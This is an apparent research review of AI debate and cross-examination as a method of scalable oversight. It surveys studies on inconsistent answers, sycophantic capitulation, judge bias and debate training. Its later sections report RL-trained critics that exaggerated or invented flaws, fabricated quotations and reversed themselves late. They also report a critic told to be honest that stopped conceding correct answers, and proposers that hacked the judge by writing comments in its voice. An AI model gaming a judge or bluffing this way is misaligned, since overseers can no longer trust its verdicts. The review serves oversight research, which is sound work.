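Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put the same questions to 13 models in several wordings. They turned off random sampling, so that any change in a model's answer came from the wording. They graded each answer as correct or incorrect, or as not attempted for factual questions, and counted how often the wordings of one question produced different grades. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave these results:

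| Question set | Correct in the original wording | Questions with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 94% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths problems) | 94% | 8% |

Most of this doesn't show up in GPT-4.1's average accuracy. On SimpleQA, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across the wordings, because the correct answers it lost and gained nearly cancelled out.

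These percentages cover every wording of a question, so they are closer to the chance of finding at least one conflict in several attempts than to the chance that a single copy conflicts. The rewording may have caused some of the conflicts, since human checkers agreed that only 92–98% of the paraphrases asked exactly the same thing. However, stricter checks didn't change the researchers' conclusions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, so the newest systems may do better than GPT-4.1.

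In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models chose the same multiple-choice answer for all six versions of a question, and those models often had low accuracy.

Asking a hard question again in the same words can also change the answer. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 100 difficult questions 20 times each. It solved 44 of them at least once, but was right in only 294 of its 880 runs on those 44. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 at least once and was right in 406 of its 800 runs on those. Opus gave no answer in 35% of all its runs and Gemini in 58%, so not all the failures were conflicting answers. Still, these questions were at the edge of what the models could do, and a dishonest debater would look for questions like that.

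The closest match to a short yes-or-no cross-examination is a guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026). One side asks yes-or-no questions to identify a Wikipedia abstract, and the other side answers and gains nothing by misleading the questioner. Five leading models answered wrongly in 0–3.5% of the judged rounds, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 3.3–20.8%. In games with 16 abstracts, Opus 5 made such an error in five of its eight games, and the other five models made none in 40 games. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a model could make the same mistake every time.

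### Giving up a correct answer

A debater that gets an unhelpful answer from a copy could follow it up by simply asking, "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tried this and four similar challenges on ten models in more than 67,000 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 changed 10% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

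Those models are now old, and the experiment didn't measure how often they would have changed their answers without a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026) added that comparison in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations, where the user either challenged the model's answer or only asked for it again. On some of the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers without being challenged.

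The arithmetic problems also show whether a model changed its answer for a good reason. In each one, a rule updates two counters over many rounds, and the model has to say whether a counter ends above some threshold. Two of the six models tested on these problems behaved very differently:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation.** It showed written working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70–91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working reached the right answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Sonnet gave up wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than right ones.
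- **Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in.** When it answered the same challenge without showing any working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. It gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points.

A single flip rate would hide this difference. Cross-examination could make both models look inconsistent, even though Sonnet's changes were mostly justified corrections.

The wording of the challenge mattered too. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved 38 points more than it did without a challenge when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more when the user mildly questioned its answer. Haiku moved 13 points more when the user stated the opposite opinion and 22 points more when the user questioned its answer. Claude Opus 5 didn't move for either challenge. These questions have no agreed answers, so the figures measure how easily the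 models move, not how often they become wrong.

Models were easiest to sway on questions where their own earlier answers had been split. A fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on those questions than on questions where all 21 earlier answers had agreed.

Pressure could also produce contradictions by making a model more likely to answer no to opposite questions. A consistent model should say yes to exactly one of "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" Huang and Zhang found that pressure made models more likely to say no overall in 37 of 90 combinations of model and challenge, and more likely to say yes in nine. In the most extreme case, Sonnet's rates of saying yes to the two questions fell by a combined 26 points. A dishonest debater could put opposite questions to two copies of a model and sometimes get a "no" from both.

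An honest debater may be able to protect an answer by showing its working. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet a correct answer with the full calculation, it abandoned the answer only 4–6 percentage points more often when challenged than when not challenged. When they gave it only the final value and verdict, the increase was 17–32 points. But the benefit was unclear on new problems, and a mistaken calculation could protect a wrong answer. A full calculation may also be too long for a 200-character reply.

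Openly released models have similar weaknesses. When asked "Are you sure?", the fully trained models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and 6–52% of the most firmly held fifth. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was more effective than asking "Are you sure?", and models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had known the answer to.

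Small models seem especially likely to get worse when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that its two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. When they began with a wrong answer, they reached the right one only 13% and 14% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found the two rates about equal in those with 7–8 billion weights.

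In the same comparison, a small Qwen model was less likely to adopt a wrong answer under an emotional challenge than under a simple one. When the researchers also counted replies that dropped the right answer without choosing another, the model seemed to give up more often under the emotional challenge, though this reversed result wasn't statistically significant. The distinction matters in debate because the dishonest debater can quote a copy's wrong answer as a direct contradiction, but can quote a reply that commits to nothing only as evasive.

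Accuracy alone doesn't show which models will keep their correct answers when challenged. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven frontier models differed greatly in how often counterarguments made them abandon such answers, even when their accuracy was similar. The models abandoned correct answers more often when the counterargument was presented as their own. This could matter in debate, where the opponent is usually a copy of the same model, although the experiment did not involve debates.

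Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are debating. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. Average confidence rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose to 57%.

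These debates were about policy, so there was no correct answer to abandon, and a debater can expect to win with a claim it doesn't believe. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the results suggest that a debater may become overconfident when opposed, whereas a model answering a user's questions might give in. Tests that ask a model "Are you sure?" may therefore overstate how often an honest debater would back down. A debater that never backs down may also fail to hedge or correct itself when it should.

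### Hedged answers in front of a model judge

An honest debater that states its uncertainty may lose credit for it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Each judge saw a reference answer and decided whether the reply was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

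| Judge | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% |

When correct answers were hedged, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of those it would otherwise have accepted, even though it had been given the right answer. Not every judge had this bias, since GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones.

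The researchers also asked judges to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o chose the right answer 93% of the time when both were worded plainly and 88% when only the right one was hedged. Making the wrong answer sound confident as well didn't help it, since GPT-4o still chose correctly 90% of the time. The weaker Llama 3 8B chose correctly 77% of the time when both answers were plain, but only 52% when the right one was hedged and the wrong one sounded confident.

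Hedging hurt a reply much more when the judge had to compare replies that might both be right or both be wrong. Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's replies to a weaker model's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's replies. The same judge barely reacted to hedges when it had a reference answer to check. A debate judge has no reference answer, so the result without one is probably the better guide to debate.

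Hedging hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones in a small test with 100 answers of each kind. They also had reference answers, so this doesn't show how people would treat hedges in a debate about a subject they don't understand.

These model judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem seems to have continued. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every model tested gave hedged job interview answers lower scores than confident ones (2.61 versus 3.28 on average). Methods for reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models remained biased or became more so.

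Confident wording also influenced newer models when they were answering questions themselves. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four open models a wrong answer as a hint, along with text on the same topic that didn't contain the right answer. When the models committed to an answer, they repeated the wrong one 59% of the time after a hedged hint and 82% after a confident one. When the text contained part of the evidence they needed, the figures fell to 30% and 53%. A debate judge that reacted the same way would favour a debater who overstated its confidence, though these models weren't judging a debate.

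More capable judges have other biases too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 15% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A majority vote among several judges didn't reliably help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

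### Inconsistency as a test for false answers

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used one language model to cross-examine another about factual claims. The examiner asked an average of six or seven questions, including follow-ups, and then decided whether the original claim was correct. Sometimes the researchers ran three examinations and took the majority verdict.

The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the chance that a rejected claim is false, assuming half of all claims are false.

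| Examination | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Chance that a rejected claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on TriviaQA, majority of three | 81% | 4% | 95% |
| ChatGPT on PopQA, majority of three | 84% | 15% | 85% |
| GPT-3 on Natural Questions, majority of three | 77% | 20% | 79% |
| GPT-3 on Natural Questions, one examination | 67% | 28% | 71% |

All three are sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many about little-known people and things, which models answer correctly less often. Cross-examination clearly worked better than chance, but based on the weakest result, a judge who started undecided would be only about 71% confident that a rejected claim was false, close to the 70% in the earlier invented example.

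Some of the rejected claims were true but incomplete. ChatGPT correctly named Ben Findon as the writer of a song, then said under questioning that he had two co-writers. The examiner rejected the original claim because Findon was "only one of the co-writers". A similar thing could happen to an honest debater that adds a detail when its opponent asks for one.

In other cases, the questioning caused the mistake. GPT-3 correctly stated that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he had joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting CP, and then claimed to have proof. The examiner concluded that the true statement was false.

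Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations closely. In about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim, the model being questioned had given a wrong answer during the examination, so more than half of these rejections had some other cause. The examiner also reached no clear verdict in 9–15% of all examinations, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

The examiner could accept a false claim if the supporting answers were also false. In about 80% of the cases where it accepted one, the other model had given at least one wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned a set of false facts that agree with one another.

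They also tested false claims that the models had written on request. After a single examination, ChatGPT rejected 84–98% of these, depending on the question set. But the researchers didn't tell the model to keep defending the false claim, as a dishonest debater would, so it could give the right answer when questioned.

GPT-3 and the version of ChatGPT used here are long out of date, but the results for GPT-4.1 allow a rough estimate for a somewhat newer model. It answered 94% of the school maths problems correctly in their original wording and gave conflicting results on 15%. Even if all the problems it first got wrong were among that 15%, it would still have given a correct first answer and a conflicting one on about 9% of the problems. A judge who treated any conflict as a sign of error would therefore have doubted at least about one in ten correct answers, and at least 60% of the answers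 it doubted would have been correct. On the harder maths problems, the judge would have doubted at least about 2% of correct answers.

The examiner's task in *LM vs LM* was also to reach the right verdict, and it could consider every answer. When GPT-3 ran three examinations and had to follow the majority verdict, it rejected more of the false claims and fewer of the true ones. A dishonest debater, by contrast, would show the judge only the answer that helped its case.

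## What do AI critics trained to win debates do with a correct answer?

Critics that learn to win debates attack correct answers as well as wrong ones. In two experiments from the summer of 2026, they exaggerated or invented flaws, used emphatic language and rarely admitted that an answer was right. The answers they attacked still became more accurate during training. In one experiment, though, the judge rejected more and more of the correct answers.

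### Agreeing first and attacking last

In July 2026, researchers reported an experiment in which language models debated competition maths problems from the harder levels of a dataset called MATH. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, responded to it. Both began as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly released model, and learned from the judge's verdicts through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward.

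The judge had to decide whether the solution was valid without seeing the right answer. In some runs the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model than the debaters, and in others it was Qwen3-30B-A3B itself. The two-turn debates ended after the critique, while the four-turn debates continued with a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

The researchers also trained proposers without a critic, rewarding some for convincing the judge and others for matching the known answer. They expected debate to do better than the first method and worse than the second, and it did with the Llama judge. All the methods gave similar results with the Qwen judge, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began.

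Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. But in the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the verdicts became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, though more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by insisting that it was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. The researchers called these critiques spurious. In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

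The solutions kept improving even as the judge turned against the correct ones, because the training method compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the average. To use invented figures, if the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution loses most of its debates but still scores six times as high on average as a wrong one. The proposer therefore keeps learning to be correct. It would stop learning only if the critic could get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

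The researchers cautioned that the published curves came from a single random seed, meaning one run of each method, although their other experiments looked similar. They had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer working alone. They hadn't tried a critic that stays fixed during training, so they couldn't say whether training the critic had helped. They blamed the spurious critiques on the rules, which rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong and gave it the last word.

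### A more reliable judge at Google DeepMind

The experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 had a better outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| What the proposer's reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
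|---|---|
| A judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| The known answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The two-point gain is small, and the analysis somewhat overstates its certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell as the proposer learned judge hacking (winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right).

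In one crude form of this hacking, proposers without an opponent began writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all their solutions contained such comments. In one example, the imaginary critic said it could find no flaws, and the judge accepted a wrong answer. Proposers that faced a real critic did not start doing this.

The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

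The critic often confirmed correct solutions early in training but rarely did by the end, even though its instructions called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm them and described misleading the judge as a failure. Critics instructed to attack as strongly as possible ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the request for honesty.

One published debate resembles the attack an honest debater would face under cross-examination. The problem was to find when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer used the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two. It noted that the rule needs care if the first term is zero, checked that case separately and found the correct answers, 64 and 1/4.

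The critic called this "incorrect and contradictory", because the proposer had limited the rule to non-zero first terms and then applied it everywhere. The two statements do look inconsistent side by side. The judge worked through the algebra, saw that the separate check was sound and ruled for the proposer. It could do this because it had the whole solution and could follow the maths.

Judges that couldn't do the maths were easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length and held its replies to under 50 words, the critic turned mainly to bluffing, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Cross-examination should prevent invented quotations if the transcript records who said what, but a debater could still choose a real quotation that misleads.

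Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the weaker judge. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable than in debates that ended with the critique, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as with the normal judge. However, the replies weren't purely honest argument, because the proposer also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

### Why the two results differ

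Both teams found that a critic rewarded for winning will try to hack the judge. Google DeepMind's judge mostly resisted this, for several possible reasons.

The most obvious difference is the limit on the critic's length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, while the July debaters could write several hundred. In a summary of their work, they reported that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. But a limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. An honest debater accused of contradicting itself would have the same trouble explaining that both its answers were correct.

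The difficulty of the problems may also matter. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the July proposer could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic paired with it mostly sees correct solutions, and it can earn a reward on those only by getting them rejected. Harder problems give the critic more real mistakes to find, so looking for them earns more reward.

Letting the critic speak last seems to explain less of the gap between the July and Google DeepMind results. Speaking last let the July critic reverse itself safely, but Google DeepMind's two-turn debates also ended with the critic, and the judge there stayed reliable. The judge's ability to check the maths is a more likely explanation, since weakening Google DeepMind's judge produced bluffing much like that in the July experiment. Kenton and colleagues tested the length limit and the judge's strength separately,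 and both mattered in their own training. But the July and Google DeepMind experiments also used different models and problems, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The teams also defined success differently. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that it may lie. On this view, a spurious critique does no harm if the proposer's answers improve. Such a critique is harder to accept under the 2020 debate rules, where each side defends its own answer and the honest side is supposed to win.

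### Judges that repeat the critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied more directly how a judge uses a critique, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They trained no models and let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. They compared these debates with sessions in which the proposer explained its answer without a critic. Debate clearly improved the judge's accuracy in five of eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other three.

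They concluded that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's reasoning instead of just summarising it. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise, and some made simple arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check.

The judge relied heavily on the critic even where debate helped. The table shows the judge's recall, which measures how well it sorted right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect).

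| Debater and judge | Critic was right | Critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Some of the drop is expected, because a critic is more likely to be wrong about hard questions, which are hard for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify the answer themselves. Deferring to the critic works as long as the critic is honest and usually right. If the critic has learned to reject everything, its opinion doesn't help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

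Further rounds of rebuttal also made little difference in these debates. This is a problem for an honest debater, which would have to use a rebuttal to explain why two of its answers only seem to conflict. A rebuttal did help Google DeepMind's weakened judge, but in that case the models had trained with a rebuttal and the critic was always hostile.

### Choosing the most damaging critique

Researchers can study the pressure to win with less compute by generating many arguments and keeping the ones the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew several solutions at random and used the most convincing, and if the critic drew ten critiques and used the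 most damaging.

This is close to the 2020 rules, which let a debater choose among ten answers from its opponent's copies, except that the critic here chooses among its own attacks.

Choosing solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on the programming problems, because the judge rated some wrong solutions above right ones. Adding a critic prevented this drop. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of a random one, did not measurably change the accuracy of the solutions. Cherry-picking could still be harmful, since the proposer could win fewer debates even while putting its best solutions first. The sample was also too small to detect modest effects.

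In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn gave results no better than having no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that selecting arguments separately for each problem can't show this.

Arcadia Alignment also noticed that honest revisions could make the judge distrust a critic. To save money, the team had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the critic had to reason in front of the judge. It would often claim to have found a flaw, retract the claim, and do the same with several more before finding a real mistake. The researchers wrote that the judge would be very suspicious of the critic by then, even though it had corrected itself openly, as an honest debater should, and was right in the end. They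 didn't measure how often this changed a verdict.

### What the late reversal says about honest revisions

None of these experiments let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, so they can't show how often cross-examination would make an honest debater lose, or how often it would expose a dishonest one.

The July experiment did not test how a judge treats an honest debater that changes its answer because the old one was wrong. The late reversal in that experiment came from the attacking critic, which had no new information about the solution. It had learned that the judge responded well to agreement followed by a forceful attack.

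The reversal suggests that weak model judges may not hold contradictions against a debater, which cross-examination relies on them to do. The critic contradicted itself in the transcript, but the judge still tended to side with it and seems to have given more weight to the emphatic last turn. A snapshot copy of the critic, saved after its first critique, could only have repeated what the judge had already read.

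A judge like this might also forgive an honest debater's correction, but probably for the wrong reason. If the judge sides with whoever sounds most certain at the end, the honest debater can safely correct itself only when it speaks last or sounds as sure as its opponent. A dishonest debater could be very persuasive to the judge by quoting the honest debater's old answer and calling it proof of lying.

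### A game that may never settle

Training under cross-examination could also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, and their rock-paper-scissors example shows how this can happen. Each team has two players who must make the same move or lose, but they can't agree on a move in secret.

If each player on a team chooses at random to be unpredictable, the teammates will match only a third of the time. An opposing team that always plays rock will match every time, so it wins seven games in nine, draws one and loses one. Choosing at random is therefore a bad strategy against a team that has settled on one move.

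But a team that always plays rock loses every game to one that always plays paper, which always loses to one that always plays scissors. Mixing the moves in other proportions doesn't help, because any mixture carries some risk that teammates won't match. If the game is a draw when both teams fail to match, the best reply to any strategy is always a single move, and every single move has another that beats it, so the teams can go on changing strategies forever. If teammates could secretly share a random choice, they could match every time without being predictable, and the ordinary solution of playing each move a third of the time would work again.

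A dishonest debater might cycle in the same way, hiding its error in one place until opponents learn to look there, then moving it to another. An honest debater would have to keep adapting to whichever attack was working at the time, even though it has no error to hide.

Training settled down in an experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run. They saw no obvious cycling, although they had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training stable. Their critics had no copies to question, so the result doesn't resolve the worry about cross-examination.

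### What an honest debater would learn

An honest debater learns from the same verdicts as its opponent, so it too will learn whatever wins. Suppose it sometimes notices a mistake in its own argument partway through a debate. To use invented figures, it might win 60% of the time if it corrects the mistake, because its opponent can quote a snapshot copy that still defends the old answer, and 70% if it stands by the mistake, because its opponent then has to prove the error. A gap like this, repeated over thousands of debates, would teach a model to stop correcting itself.

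A debater would learn to overstate its certainty for similar reasons. If it claims a 70% chance, its opponent can attack the hedge, and copies of it may disagree when they have to answer yes or no. Claiming to be certain avoids both problems, and some model judges already prefer confident wording. Conceding a small objection could also become too risky if the opponent can present the concession as an admission of lying. Despite explicit instructions to concede when the proposer was right, Google DeepMind's critic learned not to.

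**Preparing uniform answers** is partly good, since an honest debater's copies should agree on what it means by "weight". But training could also teach a model to give a stock answer to any question that looks dangerous, regardless of the evidence in that debate. Its copies would all have learned the same answer, so they could agree without secretly coordinating. To a judge, this would look like the consistency that cross-examination is meant to reward.

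Training can also discourage debaters from defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give convincing wrong answers, but after training these proposers ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because that was the easier way to win. An honest debater that defended a mistake would likewise lose often if judges could spot the mistake. The incentive to defend mistakes should therefore be strongest where judges can't check the answer, which is also where debate would be most useful.

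The experiments so far would not have detected most of these habits, because they scored only whether the final answer was right. A proposer that became more accurate but also more overconfident would have looked like a success. Showing users only the first answer after training removes the critic's bluster, but not any false certainty in the answer itself. At Google DeepMind, the same model learned to play both proposer and critic. Kenton and colleagues noted that the two roles might interfere with each other's learning, but they didn't test whether the critic's reluctance to concede carried over into the model's answers outside a debate.

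## Which rules would let an honest debater hedge or revise without losing?

Scoring debaters on the probabilities they state would protect an honest hedge, because a dishonest debater would lose points by pretending to be unsure. Revisions are harder to protect. If debaters can change their answers freely, a dishonest one can switch between two meanings of a word and call each switch an update. A better rule might let debaters change an answer but require them to give up every claim that depended on the old one.

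A rule for hedges and revisions has to stop an honest debater from losing over a harmless hedge or correction, without giving a dishonest debater the same excuse. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed several rule changes that partly meet this requirement, although they designed them for other problems.

### Comparing answers

Under the December rules, debaters argue about which answer to a question is better, not whether a claim is true. In each round, each debater poses and answers several smaller questions, and can propose different answers to the other's questions.

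This helps an honest debater whose best answer isn't a plain yes or no. If asked whether the iceberg's weight changes, it can write that the iceberg loses 26 grams of air but scales would show no difference. The judge only has to decide whether the opponent has a better answer, and a bare "yes" isn't better. A dishonest debater gains little by being vague, because its opponent can propose a more exact answer.

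The protection doesn't cover cross-examination, where a debater can still demand a yes or no from a copy. A further rule, which Barnes and Christiano didn't propose, could require the questioner to answer its own question before quoting anyone else's answer. The judge would then compare two answers instead of looking for a fault in one. This would work for questions about the world, but not for questions about what the opponent meant, which only the opponent can answer.

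Barnes and Christiano also added a question to every round about which side's main answer is better, given the questions and answers so far. They wanted to catch arguments whose separate claims are all correct but whose overall implication is misleading. A misleading pair of quotations has the same structure, because both are genuine but they don't show that the debater lied. The honest debater could choose this extra question for the next round and explain why.

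A dishonest debater could do so too. But to show that its two answers about displacement are harmless, it would have to make its argument work with one meaning, which it can't do. The rule therefore passes both tests if the judge can follow the explanation. Explaining also uses up a round, and the debate might end before it returns to the water level.

### A neutral definition

Giving the "question-definer" a wider role could also help. In the experiments with people, the definer settled what a physics problem meant. The definer didn't see the correct answer, but could read other problems from the same set to learn their usual assumptions.

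Suppose the definer could also fix the meaning of words that come up during the debate. If it defined "weight" as the reading on a set of scales, every honest copy could give the same answer. Defining "displacement" would also stop the dishonest debater from using the word sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice with its air.

However, the definer has to know that a word is ambiguous. Someone who knows no more physics than the judge probably wouldn't realise that an iceberg's weight has two meanings. A late ruling can also make a correct statement false. If the honest debater has already written that the iceberg gets lighter, meaning that it loses mass, the ruling about scales makes that statement false. Both debaters would need a chance to restate their claims after a ruling. The dishonest debater could use this to choose a better story, but would then have to keep to it.

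### Scoring a hedge

Rewarding debaters only for winning encourages them to exaggerate. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An opponent who says 99.99% looks slightly more accurate than the honest debater 98% of the time.

A proper scoring rule also accounts for how wrong each debater was. Under a logarithmic score, a debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The table shows the honest debater's score minus its opponent's, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

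| Outcome | How often | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.020 |
| The claim is false | 2% | +5.298 |
| Average | | +0.086 |

The honest debater's average lead per question is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 0.086 nats. After 50 such questions, the honest debater should be about 4.3 nats ahead, despite scoring slightly lower on 49 of them.

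Training has to reward debaters according to their scores. If it rewarded only having the higher score, the opponent would still win whenever all 50 claims were true, which happens 36% of the time if the claims are independent. Barnes and Christiano therefore trained debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

The score also penalises pretending to be unsure. Suppose a dishonest debater knows that a claim has only a 2% chance of being true, but says 50% to avoid admitting it. An opponent that says 2% outscores it by about 0.6 nats on average, a much larger penalty than the one for exaggeration in the first example. Small exaggerations are barely penalised, though. Saying 99% instead of 98% loses only about 0.004 nats on average, which might be too small to affect training.

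The scoring rule passes both tests if the claim's truth is judged reliably, which in a debate usually depends on the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The judge will then accept 88.8% of claims that have a 98% chance of being true, so a debater who is 98% confident in a claim gets its best score by saying 88.8%. The rule rewards debaters for predicting the verdict accurately, and that prediction matches their real belief only if the judge is reliable.

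### Probabilities from copies

Cross-examination could use the same scoring by letting copies state probabilities. If the honest debater thinks there is a 70% chance that the iceberg will tip over, all its copies can say about 70%, so the opponent can't collect a "yes" from one and a "no" from another. Stating probabilities also makes it easier to defend an argument with 30 independent claims, each 97% likely to be right. The debater can give a 40% chance that all 30 are right without contradicting those estimates, and the judge can check the multiplication.

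Copies should not be allowed to give probabilities about their own meaning. A debater that says "there is a 60% chance I meant the ice alone" is avoiding the question. An honest debater might have written a sentence without noticing that a word had two meanings, but it can then say so and choose one of them.

A debater's probabilities for related claims also need to be consistent. Barnes and Christiano's rule about conditional answers makes a debater take its opponent's earlier answers into account, which separate copies can't do. A questioner could instead ask one copy about several claims at once. In the example with the false total of 169 primes up to 1,000, the copy could say that there is a 50% chance that only the first count is wrong, a 50% chance that only the second is wrong, and no chance that both are right. The opponent could then no longer combine two guesses into a false admission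 that the total was correct.

Scoring could also make corrections worthwhile if each statement kept its own score after a revision. This is a suggestion, not part of the 2020 rules. Suppose an honest debater gives a 90% chance that the iceberg will float exactly as before, then realises its mistake and says 5%. The debater loses 2.30 nats for the first statement because the claim is false. It loses another 0.05 for the correction, but would lose another 2.30 if it repeated the 90%.

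A dishonest debater that makes a bold claim and withdraws it under pressure is still penalized for the original claim, so it can't avoid the penalty by calling a lie a mistake. Both debaters would have to give probabilities for the same claims, because otherwise a debater could protect its score by saying less.

### Showing the judge every answer

Four further rules would change how a debater uses its opponent's answers. All four are only suggestions for cross-examination, but published protocols include related rules that penalize debaters.

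The simplest rule is to show the judge all the answers the questioner collected, or at least the number of each kind. The training system runs the copies, so it can keep the count itself. This would make a large difference in the earlier example, where an honest copy gives a conflicting answer 10% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. The table shows how often ten questions would produce each result, assuming the answers are independent.

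| Conflicting answers out of ten | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.1% |
| One | 39% | 1% |
| Two | 19% | 4% |
| Three or more | 7% | 95% |

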